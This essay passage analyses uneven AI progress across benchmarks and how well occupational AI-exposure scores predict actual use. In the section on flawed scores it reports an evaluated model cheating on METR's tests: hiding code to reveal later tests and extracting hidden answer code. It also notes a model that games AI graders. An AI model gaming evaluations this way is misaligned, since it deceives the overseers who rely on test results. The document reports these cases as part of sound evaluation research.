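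OSWorld, another automatically scored test, asks a model to operate ordinary desktop programs. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a best model score of 12.2%, compared with about 72% for people. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on these tasks, which typically take people less than two minutes. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 72.7% on a corrected version of the test.

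*GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025) tests AI on digital work that people judge. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied real pieces of work, such as a legal brief. Other professionals then compared an AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, won or tied 12.4% of the comparisons. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

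OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete longer tasks from the company's own research without help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The table shows these results alongside Burkert and colleagues' averages for the languages with the least data and METR's result for driving.

| Group | Test | Earlier score | Later score | Growth in odds per year |
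|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, automatic scoring | FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | About 300-fold |
| Digital, automatic scoring | OSWorld | 12.2%, April 2024 | 72.7%, February 2026 | 5-fold |
| Digital, long or judged by people | GDPval | 12.4%, May 2024 | 70.9%, December 2025 | 6-fold |
| Digital, long or judged by people | OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | 6-fold |
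| Digital, long or judged by people | OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 hours | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 | 9-fold |
| Digital, little data | Translation, languages with least text | 0.33, models from 2024 | 0.51, models from mid-2026 | Not a success rate |
| Physical | Tesla driving | — | Horizon grew 1.5-fold a year | Not a success rate |

The odds of success grew far faster on FrontierMath than on the other benchmarks, as a rater using Wei's question about metrics would expect. But automatic scoring can't be the whole explanation, because OSWorld has it too and its odds grew no faster than GDPval's. A rater looking only at the metric would have expected a bigger difference between those two.

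Scores also rise faster when a test's problems are all about equally hard, because models become able to solve them at about the same time. If a test mixes easy and hard problems, scores rise more gradually, even when models are improving at the same speed. The problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 are all meant to be very hard, which probably explains some of the tier's 300-fold growth.

Scores don't necessarily rise slowly on tests judged by people, either. *Remote Labor Index* (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, 2025) tested agents on 240 complete freelance projects, such as product animations and architectural drawings, and people judged whether a client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects at launch in October 2025. At about the same time, the best model on GDPval won or tied nearly half of its comparisons. People judged both tests, but the freelance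 projects were longer and often required several kinds of file to fit together. The 2.5% is only a starting level, so it doesn't show how fast scores on the freelance projects have risen.

There is even less evidence on physical tasks. The best version of the AgiBot team's robot model succeeded 44.1% of the time in unfamiliar scenes. The team trained all the versions for one experiment, so comparing them shows the effect of more data rather than how much robot models improve in a year.

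### A shared rate of progress

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers call the shared part of the variation a general factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, summarises it as one number per model. It rests on a formula of this kind:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the score rises. The function σ is the S-shaped curve used for time horizons. When C equals D, the score is 50%.

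Under this formula, AI can appear to improve at different speeds on two tests only because one is harder. For example, one test might have a difficulty of 140 and another 150, both with a = 0.2, while the best model gains 15 points of capability a year.

| Year | Capability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 155 | 95% | 73% |

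The harder test follows the same curve as the easier one, eight months later. The easier test gains 45 points in each of the two years, while the harder one gains 11 in the first and 61 in the second. Progress on the harder test therefore looks slow in the first year and fast in the second.

If most tasks behave like this, a checklist should predict when AI will be able to do each task, not assign each a separate rate of improvement. Wei's questions could still be useful, because a shortage of data or a poor metric might make a task harder. But his claim that each task has its own rate of improvement would be mostly wrong for the tests in the index.

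The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a data insight Epoch AI published in September 2026. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of METR's 80% time horizon has corresponded to a rise of about five ECI points. Together these figures imply that the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to what METR measures directly. Progress on long software tasks has therefore been roughly what a forecaster would expect from general progress, without any extra allowance for the features of software.

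Any two scores that rise over the same years will be correlated, even if the underlying skills are unrelated. Comparing models released at about the same time is a better test of whether the skills are related. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham (2025) found a second pattern in the scores besides general capability. Some models, notably Anthropic's, were better at acting as agents and worse at mathematics and vision than their overall ability suggested. Developers' choices about what to train for evidently affect which tasks a model is relatively good at.

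The general factor also describes only the tests used to compute it. Almost all of these are digital, so the index provides almost no evidence about whether a plumbing robot would improve at the same pace.

### What benchmarks leave out

Researchers mostly build tests that are easy to score. Naam calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks, caused by the need to judge success mechanically. Witkin makes a similar complaint about METR's tasks in *Against the METR graph*, using METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Automatic scoring restricts the form of a solution and leaves less need for value judgements. On these tasks, the agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to economise on a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences.

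Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that a worker often has to find out what needs doing. The goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good. A test with a fixed answer leaves out all of this.

The bias affects Wei's metric question more than the others because it leaves no proper comparison group of tasks that lack an easy-to-apply metric. Developers also use public tests to decide what to improve, so the metric question may be a better guide to where companies will invest than to how easily a model learns.

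In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, scoring its code with automatic tests and also reviewing it by hand. *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* reports that the code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood. Common faults included missing documentation and inadequate tests. Newer models are much stronger, so the gap may now be smaller. The comparison still shows that an automatic score can greatly overstate how much work is ready to use, although it doesn't show whether AI improves more slowly at producing ready-to-use work.

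METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

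Models have nevertheless improved at designing tests. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. That is considerable progress for a task without an automatic metric. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and a change in verbal ratings can't be directly compared with a doubling every 3.6 months.

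Naam compared METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on their own work, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He puts that length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks and the ECI were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Part of the gap arises because METR's contractors work more slowly than people who already know a project. Even if they were ten times slower, roughly a three- or fourfold gap would remain, which messier work could easily explain.

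The 80% threshold is also hard to reach when employees set the tasks. If 15% of requests are too vague to complete, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, but the size of that adjustment is a matter of judgement.

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's published figures for longer tasks look better. In October its agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks 35% of the time, more often than they had completed two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that lower success rate, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be right if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. Naam's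 figure is more useful for forecasting when people can stop checking the work.

OpenAI also found large differences between kinds of research work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. How easily a task can be measured doesn't predict this order very well, since the speed of that code is easy to measure and agents did worst at writing it. How easy a task is for people may predict it better, because watching a training run for problems is probably the least demanding of the three for a trained person. These success rates are from a single point in time, though, and the tasks may differ in length.

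### When the scores themselves are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, scored by running tests on the model's code. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became one of the main measures of AI's progress in programming. In 2025 METR found that the time horizon on SWE-bench Verified was doubling in less than three months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reported a doubling time of about seven months on METR's own tasks.

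In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (at least 82 problems, or about one in six of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

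These faults distort the measured rate of progress in opposite directions. A model that has seen the answers scores higher without being a better programmer, which makes progress look too fast. Tests that reject good code lower scores and make progress look too slow, especially near the top of the scale. Correcting the trend would require knowing the size of both effects for each model. The unusually short doubling time on SWE-bench Verified is therefore poor evidence that AI was improving faster at real software problems than at METR's tasks.

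A sound test can also give an unclear result if the model cheats. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

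METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of how to count cheating shifts the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a user who wants the task done properly, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

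METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The uncertainty at the top of the scale is large even without a dispute about cheating. Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to set an upper limit. He concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be real or a statistical artefact.

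### Image generation and persuasion

AI has improved quickly at some tasks that seem to lack a good metric. Image generators, for example, went from blurry thumbnails to convincing photographs in a few years, even though nobody can compute whether a picture is beautiful and people disagree about it.

The full list accounts for the fast progress in image generation better than the metric question alone does. A careful rater would give the task three good answers, because it is digital, developers had billions of captioned pictures to train on, and a system can produce more images than any studio. The rater would answer "partly" for the metric, because people can choose between two pictures, and "no" for human ease, because painting well takes years.

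For image generation, Wei's metric question has to be about how good the finished picture is, not about the training error. A common training method adds random noise to a picture and teaches a model to predict the noise, and a program can measure the error of each prediction. But almost every machine-learning system minimises some number during training, so if training error counted as an exact metric, almost every trainable task would get a "yes" and the question would no longer distinguish between them.

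Persuasion is harder to classify. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Few people would have expected machines to be naturally good at persuasion, since it seems to depend on trust and a feel for the other person.

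After seeing this result, a defender of the list could say that donations are a single objective number. A critic could reply that a donation comes at the end of a conversation, depends heavily on the listener and doesn't show which sentence worked. Both are right, so the fairest answer is "partly". Persuasion through text is also digital and can be attempted in enormous volume. Written arguments are plentiful, but records of whether they changed anyone's mind are much scarcer, so the answer for data is also "partly".

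With those answers, the list ranks persuasion below competition mathematics but can't rank it against plumbing. The ranking predicts how fast AI will improve, so a comparison with human experts, which measures its level of ability, neither supports nor contradicts the prediction. To test it, researchers would need to measure successive models in the same way on similar audiences.

The defender can choose answers after seeing how AI has progressed, which is a bigger problem than either example. With five questions and "partly" allowed as an answer to each, the defender can give almost any fast-improving task a respectable score. Raters can prevent this only by scoring tasks without knowing how AI has since progressed, as in the test proposed earlier.

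### Whether the unevenness will last

If AI's weak skills soon catch up with its strong ones, checklists will be useful for only a few years. Toner, who works at the Georgetown research centre CSET, argued in October 2025 that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things. Two of her four reasons match Wei's questions: some tasks are harder to check than others, and cognitive work differs from physical work.

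Toner's other two reasons aren't on Wei's list, and one of them is context. A programmer can give a model an entire code base as text, but Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants through several awkward university systems, where the guidance is scattered and partly out of date and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception. This work is digital and doesn't require rare talent, but much of the necessary information isn't written down. A system built to do it at one university might also need rebuilding for the next.

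The other factor is whether someone is trying to make the AI fail. A scientist using a model for research wants it to succeed, while an agent that deals with the public may meet hackers, and a military system has an enemy. Two tasks could have the same answers to Wei's five questions and still differ in this way. Average scores are little help here, because an attacker looks for the rare input that makes the system fail.

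Toner also doubts that "cognitive" work is simply whatever people can do remotely. A senior scientist can advise on an experiment by video call, but the advice draws on decades of handling equipment. She argues that AI will acquire skills in an order that matters, with long gaps between some of them, but she does not claim that any of these skills are permanently beyond it.

Toner describes several forms of the opposing view. Some people expect a "drop-in remote worker" that can do everything a person working from home can do, so employers won't have to reorganise around its weaknesses. Others think AI will soon automate AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner's clearest example is a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, which runs from a preschooler for GPT-2 to a smart high-school student for GPT-4 and on to an automated researcher. A single scale like this can't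 represent the uneven abilities of several leading models in 2024, which could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't count how often two lines cross.

Some evidence since her talk supports convergence. By February 2026, AI systems were using computers about as well as humans on OSWorld. The gap between the languages with the most and least data narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34 on Burkert and colleagues' scale in about two years. AI systems have also repeatedly done well on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were designed to expose weaknesses, sooner than people expected. Weaknesses that researchers can turn into a digital test seem to disappear fairly quickly.

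New weaknesses also keep appearing, or old ones return. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's reading of early reactions, but it fits Toner's point about verification, since a grader may not reward a model for understanding a vague request.

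The argument that automated research will smooth out the weaknesses now has some evidence too. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to measure, where AI was already strong.

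Faster research would shorten some lags more than others. If computer use trails programming by two years and AI as a whole starts to improve twice as fast, the lag falls to one year. This calculation applies to skills that improve along with general ability. Faster research would help much less with the grants office, where someone still has to write down the unwritten rules, or with plumbing, where robots still need time to practise on pipes.

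## Which work tasks people give to AI

Benchmarks cover a small, selected part of the work people do. To compare thousands of ordinary tasks, researchers use exposure scores, which rate how far AI could perform or speed up the tasks in an occupation. For years, researchers had too little data on how people used AI at work to check these scores. Surveys and chat logs now provide that data.

### How ratings become a score

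Most of these scores start from O\*NET, the database of tasks in American occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 each judged whether a language model would at least halve the time an average worker needs for a task, without lowering quality.

If a chatbot alone would save that much time, the task is directly exposed. If the saving would require extra software, such as a tool that searches a company's records, the task is indirectly exposed. All other tasks are unexposed, including those that need hands or a lot of contact in person. For each occupation, Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three scores:

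α = share of tasks directly exposed

β = α + half the share indirectly exposed

ζ = α + the whole share indirectly exposed

O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplementary, and core tasks count double. Here is an invented job at a small hotel, with ratings that follow examples in the rubric:

| Task | Exposure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Translate letters from guests (core) | Direct | 2 |
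| Negotiate contracts with suppliers (core) | Indirect | 2 |
| Repair equipment (core) | None | 2 |
| Book restaurant tables for guests (supplementary) | Indirect | 1 |

The weights add up to 7, so:

α = 2 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.29

β = (2 + ½ × 3) ÷ 7 = 0.50

ζ = (2 + 3) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.71

Half the job is exposed on the middle score, β, if every task counts equally. But if repairs take up 70% of the working week and the other tasks 10% each, weighting by time lowers β to 0.20. Eloundou and colleagues noticed a similar problem with barbers, who looked fairly exposed because the average ignored how much each task matters to the job. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes other weights, such as how often people do each task or a language model's estimate of how long it takes.

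Other researchers built their scores differently. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) linked the abilities each occupation requires to what AI systems could do. Webb (2020) looked for overlap between the wording of patents and descriptions of job tasks. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn*, applied a rubric developed from Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's checklist. According to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, ten people rated each of 2,059 work activities on a five-point scale.

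Of these, only the 2018 score comes from a list of properties like Wei's. Eloundou and colleagues' raters judged directly whether AI would save time, without asking why. If their scores predict use well, that shows people and models can recognise suitable tasks, but not that data or a good metric made those tasks suitable.

### How well the scores predict use

The most thorough test is *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important activities for their occupation and selected the ones they did, then the ones they regularly used generative AI for. The paper defines a task's adoption rate as the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and an occupation's adoption rate as the share of its workers who use AI for any part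 of their job.

The table shows how much of the variation in adoption rates each score explains. At 100%, a score would predict every rate exactly, and at 0% it would do no better than guessing the average.

| Score | Between occupations | Between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) | 52.9% | — |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 49.6% | 43.9% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40.2% | 33.8% |
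| Webb (2020) | 22.8% | — |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | 0.6% | — |

Bick and colleagues summarise the range for occupations as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the 2018 score at the bottom.

The gap between α and ζ is surprisingly large, given that both come from the same ratings. One likely reason is that chatbots have changed since 2023, when the raters had to assume a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no recent facts. Summarising a long report or looking something up online therefore counted as needing extra software, but ordinary chatbots now do both. A forecaster in 2023 would have done much better by considering what developers could soon build rather than what a chatbot could already do.

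The α ratings were also unreliable. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of them, but each rated only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who chose that many tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. GPT-4 must have picked only about a third of the tasks that people picked. Ratings this noisy would predict use poorly even if the idea behind them were sound.

### The 2018 checklist

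The 2018 score has almost no relationship (0.6%) with who uses generative AI. This is a poor result for the older checklist, but the test is not entirely fair. The survey defined generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, while Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had a much wider range of machine learning in mind. One of their examples was assessing loan applications. A clerk whose bank uses machine learning for this would have no reason to mention it in the survey.

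The wider range matters because language models and earlier machine learning seem to suit different occupations. Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed to language models, the reverse of earlier results for machine learning as a whole. A score that was right about machine learning in 2018 could therefore have pointed to the wrong occupations for chatbots.

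Averaging probably made the score a worse predictor of chatbot use. Some of the eight original criteria have held up and others have failed, and in a single score the failures can cancel out the successes. Averaging again over all the tasks in an occupation leaves most occupations near the middle of the scale. A fairer test would compare each criterion separately with chatbot use, task by task. The result is good evidence against using the combined score to predict who uses chatbots, but weak evidence about any one criterion.

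### Where the predictions go wrong

Bick and colleagues used ζ to predict an adoption rate for each occupation. These were among the largest errors:

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
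| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |

Receptionists and chief executives are predicted to use AI at almost the same rate, but executives are about ten times as likely to use it. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers face fixed procedures, confidentiality rules and weaker incentives to experiment, while many of the unexpectedly heavy users have more freedom over how they work. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the survey didn't measure freedom at work.

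Some of the errors may also come from the survey. An occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and in a group that small, a rate of about 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Respondents came from an online panel, and construction workers who answer online surveys may use AI more than their colleagues do.

Adoption rates for single tasks are more useful for judging Wei's questions. Among the most common uses were reading documents for technical information (61.3%), preparing research reports (60.7%) and developing marketing plans (55.0%). Nobody in the survey reported using AI to collect specimens from patients or drive trucks to work sites. A small sample can miss some use, since a task with a true adoption rate of 10% would show no users in about 12% of samples of 20. But the overall pattern is clear and fits Wei's question about digital work.

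His question about metrics is a worse guide to which tasks people give to AI. No single number shows whether a marketing plan is good, yet more than half of the people who write them use AI. Only 7.9% use it to check documents for accuracy or compliance, where there is more often a right answer. These are extreme cases rather than a systematic comparison, but there is good reason to expect the pattern. Developers need a metric to score millions of attempts in training, but a worker can read and correct a single draft without one.

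### What chat logs add

In *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic matched conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and grouped the tasks by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. Directly exposed tasks accounted for 68% of Claude use and unexposed tasks for 3%, which leaves 29% for indirectly exposed tasks.

These shares mean little without knowing how many tasks got each rating. By GPT-4's ratings, about 14% of all tasks are directly exposed and 44% are unexposed. An average directly exposed task therefore had about 70 times as much Claude use as an average unexposed one:

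(68 ÷ 14) ÷ (3 ÷ 44) ≈ 71

This apparently strong result for the rating measures something different from the survey result, in which the rating explained only 6.5% of the variation between tasks. A task's share of a chat log depends on how many people do the task, what fraction of them use AI for it, and how many chats each use takes. Suppose 40% of workers do one task and 10% of them use AI for it, while 5% of workers do another task and 80% of them use AI for it. If each user has one chat, both tasks will have the same share of the log, although the second task's adoption rate is eight times as high.

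The software that sorts chats into tasks also makes errors, because it usually has no information about the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analysing data. In O\*NET's terms she is researching topics in her field, but the software may record a generic data-analysis task that isn't on the list for economics professors. More than 15% of ChatGPT use in OpenAI's data falls under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4% of workers. Editing is also one of the rubric's examples of direct exposure, so such errors probably inflate the 68%.

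Massenkoff and McCrory also found a large gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Judging by β, language models could help with 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. The 33% figure excludes tasks with too little Claude use and gives half weight to uses in which a person works with Claude instead of handing the task over. Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude used to authorise drug refills, for example, even though the task was rated fully exposed and they agreed with the rating.

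Their coverage measure can't be used to test the ratings, because it counts a task only if it was rated as doable by AI. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes this objection to hybrid scores, which combine ratings with chat logs.

### Comparisons between countries

The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* matched a week of Claude conversations from November 2025 with occupations in different countries. It calls exposure scores "remarkably accurate predictors" of use, and very few occupations were high on one and low on the other. Use per working-age person was about four times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. In middle-income countries, technology workers accounted for 48% of use and teachers for 24%, so the evidence there comes largely from these two groups.

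Managers were the main exception, with high exposure but little recorded use. This is odd because 79.7% of the American chief executives in Bick and colleagues' survey used AI. Directing an organisation's operations was the largest single use in the survey, at 4.1%, but made up only 0.2% of the Anthropic data. The sorting software may explain part of the difference, since it may classify a manager's request for Claude to improve a memo as editing rather than management.

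A British comparison gave the scores less support. In *Comparing Theoretical and Observed AI Exposure*, Coverdale (2026) ranked 15 groups of occupations twice, once by Claude use relative to employment and once by a version of Felten, Raj and Seamans's exposure score made for language models. The correlation between the rankings was 0.43 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.75), so the two may be unrelated. Legal work ranked highest on exposure but in the lower half on use. British lawyers may be cautious about AI, or they may use Microsoft Copilot, which wouldn't appear in Claude's logs.

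The measured share of each task depends heavily on which company's data is used. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, although they make up 3.4% of American employment. Among business customers the share is 52%. Collecting more conversations from the same users wouldn't correct this imbalance. Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between the task shares in OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs, and of 0.08 between Anthropic's and Microsoft's. The same score could therefore look accurate on one company's data and poor on another's.

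### Whether the scores measure more than desk work

Most of the tasks at the top of the survey involve thinking and writing, and most of those at the bottom are physical. A much simpler rule, based only on whether a task is mental or physical, might therefore predict use nearly as well. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two of the leading exposure scores largely measure this same distinction.

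Rai compared Felten, Raj and Seamans's score and Eloundou and colleagues' score with two indexes across 773 occupations, one for how much each job depends on cognitive ability and one for manual ability. The first score had a correlation of −0.91 with the manual index and the second had one of −0.83, so the manual index alone would account for 83% of the variation in the first score and 69% in the second. The two scores had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reports nearly the same correlation, 0.848, for 889 occupations.

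Cognitive jobs differ from manual ones in pay, education and much else, so economists could attribute to AI wage changes that have other causes. Rai found that the link between higher scores and higher wages reversed once he controlled for cognitive content.

This matters less for forecasting AI use, because chatbots are tools for cognitive work and a good score should favour cognitive jobs. But Rai's result limits how much credit the scores deserve for finer distinctions. They separate an accountant from a roofer, which almost anyone could do, but they give nearly the same prediction for a receptionist as for a chief executive.

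Webb's patent-based score is an exception. Rai found it almost unrelated to the other two scores and only weakly related to cognitive content, yet in the survey it explained 22.8% of the variation in adoption. If its correlation with Felten, Raj and Seamans's score is only 0.03, the two together should explain about 74% of the variation. Rai and Bick and colleagues grouped and weighted occupations differently, so testing this estimate would require a single dataset. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *AI Exposure Scores* that five scores combined predicted unemployment risk substantially better than any one alone.

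### Why use is an imperfect test

A person can have good reasons not to use AI for a task that it does well. In a simple model by Bick and colleagues, a worker uses AI when the gain in productivity outweighs the drawbacks of adopting it. These include the risk of breaking a confidentiality rule, the price of new software, legal responsibility for mistakes and the time it takes to learn. For example, AI could save a doctor time on each drug refill, but the doctor would still be responsible for an error. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) warns that low use can severely understate what AI can do in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt it.

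Whether people use AI for a task also depends heavily on who they are. In the survey, the task explained only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. The task and the worker together explained 44%. Even a perfect theory of tasks would leave most of this variation unexplained, because people who do the same task differ in whether they use AI for it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, also notes that adoption varies widely among occupations with similar exposure to AI.

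People use AI for more tasks as they get used to it. Among workers who used generative AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Early users may be more enthusiastic about AI, so Bick and colleagues also used a method meant to remove that difference. They estimated that when a worker's use of AI on other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it on a given task rises by 5 to 7 points. Use of AI for a task could therefore grow for years even if AI stopped improving at it.

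This makes usage a particularly poor measure of how fast AI improves, which is what Wei's questions are meant to predict. A hospital that drops a ban on chatbots could double its use of AI for medical records in a month with no change in the models. Image generators could improve greatly without changing the adoption rate among designers who already use them every day.

Repeating the exposure ratings each year wouldn't solve the problem. Lund and colleagues describe an attempt to apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric with three newer models. The models' average exposure ratings differed 3.6-fold, and the ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. A rise in the score from one year to the next could therefore come from a change in the model doing the rating rather than any improvement in AI.

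Mertens and colleagues used a more informative method, giving different models the same text-based tasks and having people judge the results. This method doesn't depend on whether a worker's employer allows AI, but it leaves out physical work, so it can't test the scores' broadest distinction.
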